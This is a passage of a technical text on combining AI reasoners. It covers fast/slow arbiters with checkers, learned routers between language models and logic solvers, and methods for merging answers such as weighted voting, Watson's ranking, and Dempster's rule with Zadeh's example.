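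The system saves time when F < p × S, where F is the fast reasoner's time, p is the share of problems on which the arbiter accepts its answer, and S is the average time the slow reasoner would have needed for those problems. S is usually lower than the slow reasoner's overall average because the fast reasoner tends to succeed on easy problems. A developer who uses the overall average will therefore overestimate the saving.

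### Replacing confidence with a checker

Plans are easy to check by simulation. These checks give the arbiter better information than a reasoner's confidence, which is often a weak sign of which answers are wrong. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) built a version called SOFAI-LM around such checks. Its fast reasoner is a language model and its slow reasoner is a reasoning model, so both are statistical.

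One task was to colour the vertices of a graph with at most k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The checker calculates the share of edges that satisfy this:

C = edges with two different colours / all edges

If C is below 1, the fast model receives a list of the conflicts and tries again, up to 15 times. If it still fails, or stops improving, the arbiter calls the reasoning model. In the other task, repairing faulty programs, the checker runs the repaired program on a set of tests, requires it to pass them all, and reports a failed test back to the model.

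| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 25 vertices | 42% | 2% |
| Repairing Python programs | 70% | 37% |
| Repairing C++ programs | 73% | 40% |

SOFAI-LM was also faster on all three. The fast model was Granite 3.3 and the reasoning model was DeepSeek R1, each with 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. The fast model also got up to 15 checked attempts, while the reasoning model got only one. On the graphs, a reasoning model that solves 2 per cent alone can't have contributed much to the 42 per cent. Most of the improvement must have come from the checker and the repeated attempts, and little of it from choosing between the two models.

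When the arbiter called the reasoning model, it had to decide what to pass on. Including the fast model's failed attempts helped with program repair but made the results worse for colouring, where passing on the problem alone worked best. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program needs only a local repair, while a wrong colouring may have to be redone from the start.

### What a checker can and cannot confirm

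If C = 1, the colouring is valid. Anyone can confirm this by checking each edge, without knowing how the model found the answer. But the checker has to be correct. In an example from Khandelwal and colleagues with ten vertices and 12 edges, the model gives vertices f, h, i and j the same colour. The printed feedback to the model lists the three conflicts between h, i and j but omits the one between f and i, so the correct score is 8/12, not 9/12.

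The checker cannot confirm that no valid colouring exists. The instructions allow the model to answer "NOT SOLVABLE", but that answer contains no colours to check. Fifteen failed attempts don't prove that the problem is unsolvable either, because a better model might succeed on the sixteenth. With four colours and 25 vertices, there are 4²⁵ possible colourings, about 1.1 quadrillion.

Some graphs can be proved uncolourable with four colours by finding five vertices that are all connected to each other, and a reviewer can check those ten edges by hand. But many uncolourable graphs contain no such group. For these, a symbolic solver would be a more useful slow reasoner than a second language model, because it can search systematically and rule out many colourings at once. The published comparisons of success on 25-vertex graphs use only solvable graphs, so they don't show how often the system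 wrongly gives up.

Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence of correctness than a valid colouring, because a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. In SOFAI-LM, the same tests supplied the feedback and measured success, so a repair that fitted only those tests would have counted as correct.

### Motion planning with verified routes

*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) applied the same principle to simulated robots that have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The fast reasoner is a neural network trained on the slow reasoner's successful routes. The arbiter simulates the network's complete route and accepts it only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise it calls the slow reasoner, which is either model predictive control (MPC), which optimises a stretch of the future route, or a control barrier function (CBF), which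 corrects each step to keep the robot away from obstacles.

They tested 500 problems in each of six kinds of environment. Route quality combines length, smoothness and distance from obstacles, with 1 as the best score:

| Method | Success | Mean time | Route quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 36.4% | 230 ms | 0.60 |
| CBF alone | 82.0% | 657 ms | 0.80 |
| Network, then CBF | 84.1% | 983 ms | 0.73 |
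| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5,708 ms | 0.84 |
| Network, then MPC | 85.1% | 4,979 ms | 0.78 |

Combining the network with MPC took 13 per cent less time than MPC alone, but combining it with CBF took longer than CBF alone, because CBF was already fast. The difference is clearest in spaces with a few large obstacles, where the network solved 83 per cent of problems by itself. There, adding the network cut the average time from 3,439 to 1,473 milliseconds with MPC but raised it from 121 to 349 milliseconds with CBF.

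Averages also hide the delay on hard problems, for which the system has to run both reasoners. With MPC alone, 90 per cent of problems took no more than 7.1 seconds, but that figure rose to 8.1 seconds when the system tried the network first. A robot with a fixed deadline might therefore do better with MPC alone, even though it is slower on average.

Quality falls because the check accepts any route that reaches the goal, even one that passes close to an obstacle, so the arbiter doesn't check whether MPC would find a better one. Russell and Wefald's formula would count that improvement as part of the gain. A pass-or-fail check avoids having to estimate the gain but, like a Simplex monitor, it ignores any criterion that nobody specified.

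Yan and colleagues also tried giving MPC the network's rejected route as a starting point. As with the failed colourings, this didn't reliably help. In environments with dead ends, MPC solved 311 of the 364 rejected problems with the route and 331 without it. They had considered using the network's confidence to pick out the useful routes, but found it too unreliable.

The network continued to learn from the slow reasoner, so this system can also drift towards the fast reasoner. After five rounds of training, the average success rate of the network taught by CBF rose from 36 to 50 per cent on held-out test problems. The drift is less worrying here than on the grid because every proposal still has to pass the check, as with the retrained rover. In environments with a series of walls, the success rate of the network taught by MPC fell from 12.6 to 4.4 per cent, which would slow the system by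 making the arbiter call MPC more often.

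## Learned selectors and how often they choose wrongly

SOFAI's arbiter receives the fast reasoner's answer before deciding whether to call the slow reasoner. A selector that receives only the question can instead learn from past questions which reasoner tends to answer each kind correctly.

### Training a selector

The bank could train a selector like this:

1. Collect past transfers that the bank now knows to be fraudulent or legitimate.
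2. Run every reasoner on every transfer, and record which ones were right and what each run cost.
3. Train a model to predict, from the details of a transfer alone, the probability that each reasoner will be right.
4. For a new transfer, choose the reasoner with the best combination of predicted correctness and cost.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the last step as a score for each reasoner m:

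score(m) = (1 − λ) × p(m) − λ × c(m)

Here p(m) is the predicted probability that reasoner m will be right, and c(m) is its cost, rescaled to be comparable with p(m). Someone has to choose λ, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the selector ignores cost, and at 1 it always picks the cheapest reasoner.

In an invented example, the classifier costs 0.1 and the case library 0.3. The table shows the selector's predictions for three transfers and how the two reasoners actually did:

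| Transfer | Classifier, predicted | Classifier, actual | Library, predicted | Library, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | right | 0.80 | right |
| B | 0.65 | wrong | 0.80 | right |
| C | 0.70 | right | 0.95 | wrong |

Each reasoner alone gets two of the three transfers right. An oracle, a hypothetical selector that always picks a reasoner with the right answer if there is one, gets all three. The oracle gap is the difference in accuracy between the oracle and the best single reasoner, here one transfer in three. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, point out that this gap equals the share of questions that the best reasoner gets wrong and at least one other gets right.

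With λ = 0, the selector picks the classifier for A and the library for B and C. It gets two right, no better than either reasoner alone, because its bad choice on C cancels its good choice on B. With λ = 0.5, the scores for B are 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.275 for the classifier and 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 for the library. The selector now picks the classifier for B and still picks the library for C. It gets only A right, so a selector can do worse than either reasoner alone.

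The model in step 3 can be a neural network or something very simple, such as a nearest-neighbour selector, which finds the most similar training questions and picks the reasoner that did best on them. This selector is itself a case-based reasoner, with cases that record how other reasoners performed, and a reviewer can look at the past questions behind each choice.

Several reasoners often get the same question right. If an engineer marks one as the correct choice in the training record and the rest as wrong, the selector learns from arbitrary labels. Shihab and colleagues avoid this by predicting a separate probability for each reasoner.

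### Choosing between logic solvers

Symbolic reasoners accept different kinds of problem, so a system with several of them needs a selector. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025), the selector is a language model that follows instructions and has no record of which solver succeeded on which problem. It splits a text into separate problems and labels each with one of four types. A router then sends each problem to the solver for its type: Pyke for chains of simple rules, Prover9 for first-order logic, MiniZinc for constraint puzzles, or Z3 for constraints that can include arithmetic. A language model translates the problem into the solver's formal language, and a language model turns the solver's result into an answer.

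Xu and colleagues tested the system on a mixture of five datasets, from logic puzzles to matching patients with clinical trials. With GPT-4o as the language model, the system got 92.1 per cent of answers right. When they assigned solvers at random, the figure fell to 29.0 per cent. GPT-4o without any solver got 65.1 per cent. Choosing the right solver matters a lot here, although the random version also had to translate the original text instead of the parts extracted for a particular solver.

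The small model Qwen-2.5-7B chose the intended solver 97.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o (98.0 per cent), but only 12.6 per cent of its final answers were right. It got none right on three of the five datasets. The main cause was that it often broke the solver's syntax rules when translating problems into code. Fine-tuning it on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations raised the system's score to 50.1 per cent, but the original model got 60.8 per cent right when it reasoned step by step without a solver.

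Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolLKG*, found a similar mismatch with a different design. Their system uses the language model Llama-3.3-70B to turn a text into a graph of entities, rules and constraints. The router looks at the relevant part of the graph and picks Z3 if it contains many constraints, Prover9 if it consists mostly of rules, and Pyke for simple questions about relationships. On 500 problems, 100 from each of five datasets, it chose the intended solver 86.0 per cent of the time. The table combines the results of both studies:

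| Language model and dataset | Intended solver chosen | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mixed | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, mixed | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mixed | 97.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AR-LSAT | 100% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, LogicalDeduction | 100% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ProofWriter | 92% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, FOLIO | 85% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ProntoQA | 53% | 100% |

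The router chose the right solver for every problem in AR-LSAT, a set of law school admission puzzles, but the system got only 57.9 per cent of the answers right. On ProntoQA, the router confused Pyke with Prover9 in almost half the cases, because the phrase "true or false" in the questions resembles the wording that usually indicates a Prover9 problem. The system still got every answer right in the main test. Fan and colleagues explain that both solvers can handle this kind of rule chain, so the confusion did little harm.

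"Intended" also means only that the researchers had assigned that solver to the dataset. Xu and colleagues assigned Pyke to ProofWriter, while Fan and colleagues assigned Prover9, so a router that always matched one team's choice would score zero on that dataset by the other's. Neither figure measures how often a different solver would have given a better answer. Sometimes it may have been best to use no solver. On FOLIO, GPT-4o got 76.0 per cent right when it was told the problem type and answered directly, compared with 69.1 per cent through the solver.

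Some failures are also easier to notice than others. Invalid code makes the solver stop with an error, and an arbiter can respond by trying another reasoner. GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly valid code with the wrong meaning, or a correct result matched to the wrong answer option. In those cases the solver runs normally and the trace looks fine. Today's leading models are much stronger than the ones tested and probably write less invalid code, so a larger share of their errors would be hard to detect.

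Very short problems were harder to route. Xu and colleagues gave the system puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects, and it did better as the number of objects grew. With three objects it often misjudged the type of problem, perhaps because the text contained fewer clues. The system also had trouble when each input contained three problems, getting all three right in only 54.4 per cent of cases. If its errors had been independent and splitting the text had caused no new ones, the figure would have been 0.921³, or about 78 per cent.

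Someone testing such a system therefore has to check both the choice of solver and the final answers. To tell whether a choice was wrong, they also need to run the solvers the router rejected.

### Choosing between language models

Most research on learned selectors is about choosing between language models, which are all statistical reasoners. These studies test selectors on hundreds of thousands of answers, but they can't show how well a selector would choose between rules, cases and a classifier. Companies also use such selectors in their products, including OpenAI in GPT-5.

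Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, collected answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. In one test, selectors chose among 20 small models on 15 datasets covering mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotions in dialogue. Li and colleagues trained the selectors on 70 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% |
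| RouterDC, a trained selector | 61.33% |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.01% |
| Best selectors (Model-SAT, Avengers) | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.10% |
| Oracle | 91.64% |

The best selectors gained about four points over the best single model, out of a possible 23.6. One of them, Avengers, trains no neural network. It sorts the questions into 64 clusters by similarity and sends each question to the model that did best in its cluster. Model-SAT, which trains about 14 billion parameters, did equally well.

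The selectors did badly on questions that few models could answer. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, the Avengers selector picked one of those models 24.6 per cent of the time. That is better than random choice, which would have picked one at most 15 per cent of the time.

In another test, with 13 large models, GPT-5 alone scored 65.96 per cent, the best selector 68.58 and the oracle 85.66. Some selectors mainly saved money, and the best of these matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7 per cent lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 49.67 per cent on nine of the ten datasets, where GPT-5 alone averaged 65.6. OpenRouter chose from its own, larger set of models, which included GPT-5, so it would have scored higher by always choosing GPT-5.

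### The routing plateau

Lu and colleagues compared 21 selection methods on five benchmarks to find out whether better designs would help. On average, the top five methods were only 0.22 percentage points apart, and even the best versions were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 76.95 per cent, and the best method averaged 77.01 per cent. They call this the routing plateau.

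The researchers think the selectors mostly learn which models are good overall, and much less about which model will succeed on a particular question. To test this, they looked at hard questions, which about 30 per cent of the models or fewer could answer. The selectors they examined chose much the same models for these as for all questions, usually the one with the best overall record, although the models that answered correctly were more varied. Hard questions made up between 9 and 43 per cent of each benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 per cent of the gap between the selectors and the oracle.

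Another measure, concordance, shows the same weakness. When one model answered a question correctly and another did not, concordance is the share of such pairs in which the selector rated the correct model higher. It works much like AUROC, with 0.5 as chance, but compares different models on the same question. On the benchmark Lu and colleagues built, the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.665, and eleven trained selectors scored between 0.637 and 0.667.

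Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger model to represent the questions, and fine-tuned that model for the task. Together, these changes improved eight selectors by an average of only 1.24 points, leaving them 13.27 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour method, with the extra data and the larger model but no fine-tuning, reached the same average accuracy of 69.38 per cent.

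Equally accurate selectors can make different choices. On one benchmark, some pairs of leading selectors chose different models for as many as 70 per cent of the questions. Each was right on some questions that the other got wrong, and these differences nearly cancelled out. If the bank replaced its selector with an equally accurate one, its overall error rate might stay the same while many customers got a different decision. A reviewer who compared only the accuracy figures would miss these changes.

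### When a selector always makes the same choice

A selector can also look accurate while making the same choice almost every time. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three versions of a router to send each question to the right size of model. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, was the right choice for 79.3 per cent of the 3,000 test questions. All three versions scored 79.3 per cent because they had learned to choose the smallest model, and they almost never recognised a question that needed a larger one.

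Accuracy stayed between 79.27 and 79.30 per cent whether the router was given all 13 features of a question, only its length, or everything except its length. This failure is known as routing collapse.

The collapse reduced accuracy most on questions unlike those in the training data. On questions like those in the training data, the collapsed router answered 78.7 per cent correctly, compared with 86.6 per cent for the oracle. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the figures were 54.1 and about 82.1 per cent, and on medical exam questions they were 39.2 and about 83.3 per cent.

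A problem that accuracy hides can be found by measuring recall for each reasoner, which is the share of the questions needing that reasoner that the selector sent to it. The collapsed router had a recall of nearly 100 per cent for the smallest model and about zero for the others, so it misdirected about 620 of the 3,000 questions. The same could easily happen at the bank. If the classifier is the right choice for 97 per cent of transfers, a selector that always chooses it is 97 per cent accurate, even though it never uses the case library.

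### How much of the gap is luck

Researchers disagree about what the oracle gap means. One reason is that a language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The usual oracle counts a question as correct if any model happened to answer it correctly on the recorded run, but a selector has to choose one model before the outcome of that run is known.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two. Let p(m) be the probability that model m answers a given question correctly. The best possible selector picks the model with the highest probability:

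R = max p(m)

If the models' answers are independent, the probability that at least one of them is right is:

U = 1 − ∏ (1 − p(m))

U − R is the part of the oracle's accuracy that no selector could reach by choosing one model in advance. If ten models each have a 10 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, R is 0.10 and U is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. The oracle would answer 65 per cent of such questions correctly, and a perfect selector would answer 10 per cent.

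Chen measured the difference with 11 open models and 30 stored answers from each model to each question. It was 0.37 percentage points on the school mathematics test GSM8K, 3.54 on the harder MATH-500, and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These values assume independent answers. If the models could overlap to any degree, the same success rates would mean the difference on GPQA-Diamond could be anywhere from 0 to 7.74 points.

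Chen shows that such a number can't be turned into a single "share of the gap that is noise", because the share depends on the selector used for comparison. A more accurate selector has a smaller gap, so a larger share of it looks like noise. On GPQA-Diamond, U was 87.8 per cent. A selector with an accuracy of 70 per cent would be 17.8 points below that, and the 5.1 points would be 29 per cent of its gap. For a selector with an accuracy of 80 per cent, the gap would be 7.8 points, and the same 5.1 points would be 65 per cent of it.

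Lu and colleagues checked their benchmark for lucky answers by running each model ten times and counting it as correct only if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent, and about 93 per cent of the gap remained, so luck was a small part of it on that benchmark.

Luck may account for much more of the oracle's lead on multiple-choice tests with many weak models. In LLMRouterBench, the best small model scored 59.3 per cent on GPQA, while the oracle, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, scored 97.0. GPQA has four options per question, so if 20 models guessed randomly and independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75²⁰ = 99.7 per cent of the questions. An oracle score of 97 per cent is therefore very weak evidence that the models know different things.

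*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) compares the gap with what sampling noise alone would produce. For models that had received only light additional training, noise reproduced much of the gap, and no selection rule clearly improved on a single model. Stronger training on different datasets created real specialists, but selectors gained only at the performance thresholds where the specialists differed.

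Scoring errors can also make the gap look too small. Garg and Sagtani found that the gap on MMLU was 13 points larger when they graded answers against the answer key than when an AI judge scored them.

### How much of the gap is task type

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, asked whether a short table like the bank's could do the selector's job. He had 14 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, answer 294 questions. The questions covered seven types of task, such as coding, mathematics and extracting data from documents, each in English, Korean and Hindi. When he repeated the test with the same settings, 5.37 per cent of the scores changed.

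Lee counted a model as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 questions right and the oracle 274, a gap of 29. Using the best model for each type of task recovered 21 of the 29, and seven of the remaining eight were coding problems. Choosing by language as well recovered two more.

Lee finally adopted a table that also took cost into account. Routing with it produced 262 correct answers for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 produced 245 for $7.69. Such a table has only 21 entries, one for each combination of task and language, so a reviewer can read all of them, which is impossible with the parameters of a trained router.

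The main weakness is that Lee chose the entries and measured the result on the same 294 questions. With 14 questions per entry, some winners were probably lucky, and the table would do worse on new questions. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may reflect peculiarities of the datasets. Even the starting point is uncertain, because five different models came out as the best depending on how Lee scored the answers and which of them he counted.

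Task type explained much less of the gap between the best single model and the oracle in LLMRouterBench. Picking the best small model for each dataset recovered 5.1 of the 23.6 points, or 22 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in Lee's study. One likely reason is that Lee required two correct runs, which removed many lucky answers from the oracle's score. His models were also stronger and his sample much smaller. Both studies still support the same practical rule, that a trained selector should have to outperform a simple table of the best model for each dataset before anyone accepts the loss of readability. The best trained selectors in LLMRouterBench did not beat such a table, although the comparison is slightly unfair to them because Li and colleagues picked the best model for each dataset in hindsight.

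### How much a selector could ever gain

A selector may be unable to close the gap to the oracle even when none of that gap comes from luck. Suppose that exactly one of two reasoners is right on every question, that each is right half the time, and that nothing in the question indicates which. The oracle scores 100 per cent, but every selector that sees only the question scores 50 per cent on average.

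Shihab and colleagues therefore distinguish the oracle gap from the gain that a perfect selector could achieve with the information it has. That gain can't exceed the oracle gap, and may be zero even if the oracle gap is large. A trained selector may gain less than a perfect one, or do worse than the best single model.

They tested this with eight small models on four benchmarks. After allowing for chance, including the fact that they had picked the best model on the same questions, they confirmed an oracle gap on all four. The best selectors that saw only the question closed between 7.5 and 14.4 per cent of it. The table compares this with the other studies:

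| Models and test | Oracle gap | Gain of best selector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small models, 15 datasets | 23.6 points | 3.9 points | 17% |
| 13 large models, 10 datasets | 19.7 points | 2.6 points | 13% |
| 8 small models, ARC-Challenge | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 14% |
| 8 small models, MMLU | 30.7 points | 2.3 points | 7% |
| 14 recent models, Lee's table | 9.9 points | 5.8 points | 59% |

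The last row is the only one without separate test questions, and is probably too optimistic for that reason.

Shihab and colleagues also calculated a range for the true gain of the best of eleven selection policies, which included always using the same model. On every benchmark the range started at zero, and its upper end was between 12 and 21 points. With only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, they could rule out neither a zero gain nor a large one.

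A poor result also doesn't prove that the question contains no useful information, since a better method might find it. The experiment by Lu and colleagues is stronger evidence of a limit, because training on 13 times as many questions helped so little. They suggest giving the selector more information, such as the beginning of each model's answer. The system would then need to start several models for each question, which loses part of the saving from early selection.

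The solver tests are more encouraging for systems whose reasoners differ in kind. A constraint puzzle looks different from a chain of rules, and the wrong solver often can't handle the problem at all, so the selector can get most of what it needs from the question. Some of the bank's choices are like this. Whether a rule covers a transfer depends only on the amount, the payee and other recorded details, so no selector has to learn it. Choosing between the classifier and the case library for an unfamiliar payee is more like choosing between two language models, and the bank may find that nothing in the transfer predicts which will be right.

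## Merging several answers into one

If nothing in a transfer predicts which reasoner will be right, the bank can run all of them and combine their answers. The combined answer may differ from every answer that went into it, so a reviewer can't always trace it to one reasoner and has to examine the formula and the numbers it used. In a Fail-Safe Union, one strict verdict decides the outcome, but most methods below let several weak reasons outweigh a strong one.

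### Weighted voting

The simplest method gives each reasoner i a weight wᵢ and picks the answer with the largest total:

answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ × vᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is 1 if reasoner i gave answer a, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two possible answers, the reasoners make mistakes independently, and the bank knows the probability pᵢ that each is right. The best weight is then the log-odds:

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

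A reasoner that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The weights don't depend on each other, so the bank could add a fourth reasoner without changing the first three weights.

In an invented example, a reasoner that is right 90 per cent of the time votes to hold a transfer, and two that are right 80 per cent of the time vote to release it. The weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 1.39, so release wins by 2.77 to 2.20 and has a 64 per cent chance of being right. But if the two weaker reasoners learned from the same data and always agree, the second vote adds no information. The correct count is then 2.20 to 1.39 in favour of holding, which has a 69 per cent chance of being right. The trace would show the same three votes whether or not the two weaker reasoners were independent.

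These figures also assume that fraud is as common as honest payment. If 96 per cent of transfers are legitimate, the bank should add ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.18 to the total for release, and the best reasoner could no longer win the vote alone.

### Learned weights

The bank can also fit all the weights together on past transfers, which lets the fit take some account of overlap between reasoners. A common method is logistic regression:

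f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + Σₘ βₘ × xₘ

Each xₘ is a score, βₘ is its weight, and β₀ is a constant. The result f(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the bank can use as a probability of fraud. Suppose the fitted weights are 5 for the classifier's score, −3 for similarity to a legitimate case, and 0.5 for an empty result from the rule engine, with a constant of −2.5. For the customer's transfer, z = −2.5 + 5 × 0.72 − 3 × 0.81 + 0.5 = −0.83, which gives a fraud probability of 0.30. A reviewer can see how much each score raised or lowered z.

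### IBM Watson

The best-documented large system of this kind is Watson, which IBM built for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and which beat two former champions in 2011. For each clue, it generated hundreds of candidate answers, and many separate programs scored them. Some compared the candidate with passages of text, some checked dates, and others used a knowledge base to check whether the candidate was the right type of thing. Most of these programs only scored candidates and did not propose any, so they were not reasoners in the full sense.

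Gondek, Lally and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, describe how Watson turned the scores into a ranking and a confidence. They trained the merging stage on about 25,000 old questions, which yielded 5.7 million pairs of question and candidate with 550 features each. It worked in seven phases:

1. Rank all the candidates and keep the best 100.
2. Rank them again, with separate weights for some classes of question, such as puzzles and dates.
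3. Adjust the result for rare classes that have little training data.
4. Merge different names for the same answer, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", and combine their evidence.
5. Rank the top five again with a model trained only on leading candidates.
6. Share evidence between related answers.
7. Join several answers if the question asks for more than one.

The sixth phase helped with a clue about which country has Sunan International Airport. Most texts mention the airport together with Pyongyang, so evidence that should have counted for North Korea went to Pyongyang instead.

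Phase four could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, for example if Watson wrongly merged "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and kept the second name. Watson therefore normally kept whichever name had ranked higher before the merger.

Gondek and colleagues tried support vector machines, neural networks and decision trees, but logistic regression consistently did better. The full stage was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a single logistic regression on the same kind of scores, and its precision on the 70 per cent of questions with the highest confidence was 5.9 points higher. Better treatment of missing scores accounted for 2.4 of the 4.5 points. Many scorers produced no score for a given clue, and Watson treated a missing score as a feature of its own, different from a score of zero. The additional phases and question classes contributed another 1.6 points.

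The baseline already merged the scores with learned weights, so the 4.5 points measure the gain from merging them more carefully, not Watson's gain over its best single scorer.

Watson's most famous mistake came in a final round with the category "U.S. Cities". The clue was for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Watson answered "Toronto" with 14 per cent confidence. The correct answer, Chicago, was second with 11 per cent. In ordinary rounds Watson could decline to answer when its confidence was low, but the final round required an answer, though Watson bet only 947 dollars on it.

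David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, explained afterwards that Watson had learned to give category titles little weight because correct answers often don't fit them literally. A rule that excluded every city outside the United States would have prevented this mistake, but similar rules would have removed correct answers to other clues. Watson's low confidence gave people reason not to rely on the answer, but it didn't show them that the category had counted for too little.

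### Possibilistic combination of rules and cases

Watson's weights came from thousands of questions with known answers. A designer without such data can set the strengths of rules and cases by hand and combine them with fixed formulas. *Integrating Case Based And Rule Based Reasoning* (Dutta and Bonissone, 2013; first presented in 1990) describes MARS, a prototype that uses this approach to give advice on company takeovers. Dutta and Bonissone objected to CABARET's separate controller because it is difficult to find heuristics for it that work in different, complex domains. MARS instead stores each past case as a rule, and the ordinary rule engine combines the cases with the other rules.

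One of the cases in MARS is Mobil's attempt to take over Marathon in 1981, which Marathon fought with an antitrust suit. MARS replaces the two companies' names with variables and checks how far the conditions of the old case hold for a new takeover. It then uses the precedent as one argument that a suit would succeed, alongside ordinary rules such as one about the target's political lobby.

If a rule's conditions hold to degree b and the rule has strength s, its conclusion gets the support T(s, b). The function T, a triangular norm, extends the logical "and" to degrees between 0 and 1. Two lines of argument with support c₁ and c₂ combine through the matching "or":

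S(c₁, c₂) = 1 − T(1 − c₁, 1 − c₂)

MARS offers five versions of T. The table applies three of them to invented numbers. The precedent's conditions hold to 0.8 and its rule has strength 0.7, while the lobby rule's condition holds to 0.8 and its strength is 0.5:

| T(a, b) | Support from precedent | Support from lobby | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| a × b | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
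| min(a, b) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Dutta and Bonissone call the first version the most conservative, and it does give each line of argument the least support. But if the designer also uses it for the "or", it gives the highest combined support, because it adds the support for the two lines as if they had nothing in common. The last version treats the weaker line as part of the stronger one. As with the vote, the designer is making an assumption about overlap, but here it is written in the formula, where a reviewer can find it.

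MARS also records ignorance. Each conclusion has an interval [L, U], where L is the support for it and 1 − U is the support against it. When several sources report on the same fact, MARS takes the highest L and the lowest U. If the bank's classifier gave [0.6, 0.9] for fraud and the case library gave [0.1, 0.7], the result would be [0.6, 0.7]. An "unknown" from the rule engine is [0, 1] and changes nothing, whereas a Fail-Safe Union would count it as a hold. If the library instead gave [0.1, 0.4], the lower limit of 0.6 would exceed the upper limit of 0.4, and the arbiter could detect the contradiction.

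Dutta and Bonissone give no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how well this works in practice. Someone also has to work out the reasons behind each old decision before storing it as a rule, which Dutta and Bonissone describe as possible but difficult.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

The Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence also separates ignorance from doubt. A source divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers. A classifier might put 0.7 on "fraud" and 0.3 on "fraud or legitimate", which means that it has no information about how to divide the 0.3. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses:

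m(X) = 1/(1 − K) × Σ m₁(Y) × m₂(Z), summed over all Y and Z whose overlap is X

K is the conflict, the sum of the products for which Y and Z do not overlap. The rule discards these products and divides the rest by 1 − K so that they sum to 1 again.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, criticised this step in a 1979 memorandum. In his example, which the R Project's *Zadeh Example* retells, two doctors examine a patient. The first gives a probability of 0.99 to meningitis (A) and 0.01 to a brain tumour (B). The second gives 0.99 to concussion (C) and 0.01 to a tumour. The products are:

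| | Second doctor: C, 0.99 | Second doctor: B, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: A, 0.99 | 0.9801 (conflict) | 0.0099 (conflict) |
| First doctor: B, 0.01 | 0.0099 (conflict) | 0.0001 (both B) |

The conflict K is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. Only B, the tumour, is left, and its mass is 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1. Under the rule, a tumour is certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

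The result depends on the zeros. The first doctor gave no mass to concussion and the second gave none to meningitis, so each ruled out the other's diagnosis. If both doctors are reliable and the patient has one of the three conditions, it must be a tumour. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the answer stays the same whatever positive masses the doctors give to tumour.

Replacing the zeros with small probabilities changes the result greatly. Suppose each doctor moves 0.01 from the favoured diagnosis to the one previously excluded, giving 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The products for A, B and C are then 0.0098, 0.0001 and 0.0098. Dividing each product by their sum gives A and C 49.7 per cent each and B 0.5 per cent.

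If a model rounds a probability of 0.004 down to 0.00, the arbiter rules out that answer instead of treating it as unlikely, and no amount of evidence from the other reasoners can reverse this.

### Replies to Zadeh and other rules

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. In *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (1993), Wilson thinks Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory from Dempster's work, convincingly answered Zadeh's criticisms. The rule is for independent and equally reliable sources, as *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) notes, and two doctors who contradict each other almost completely can't both be reliable.

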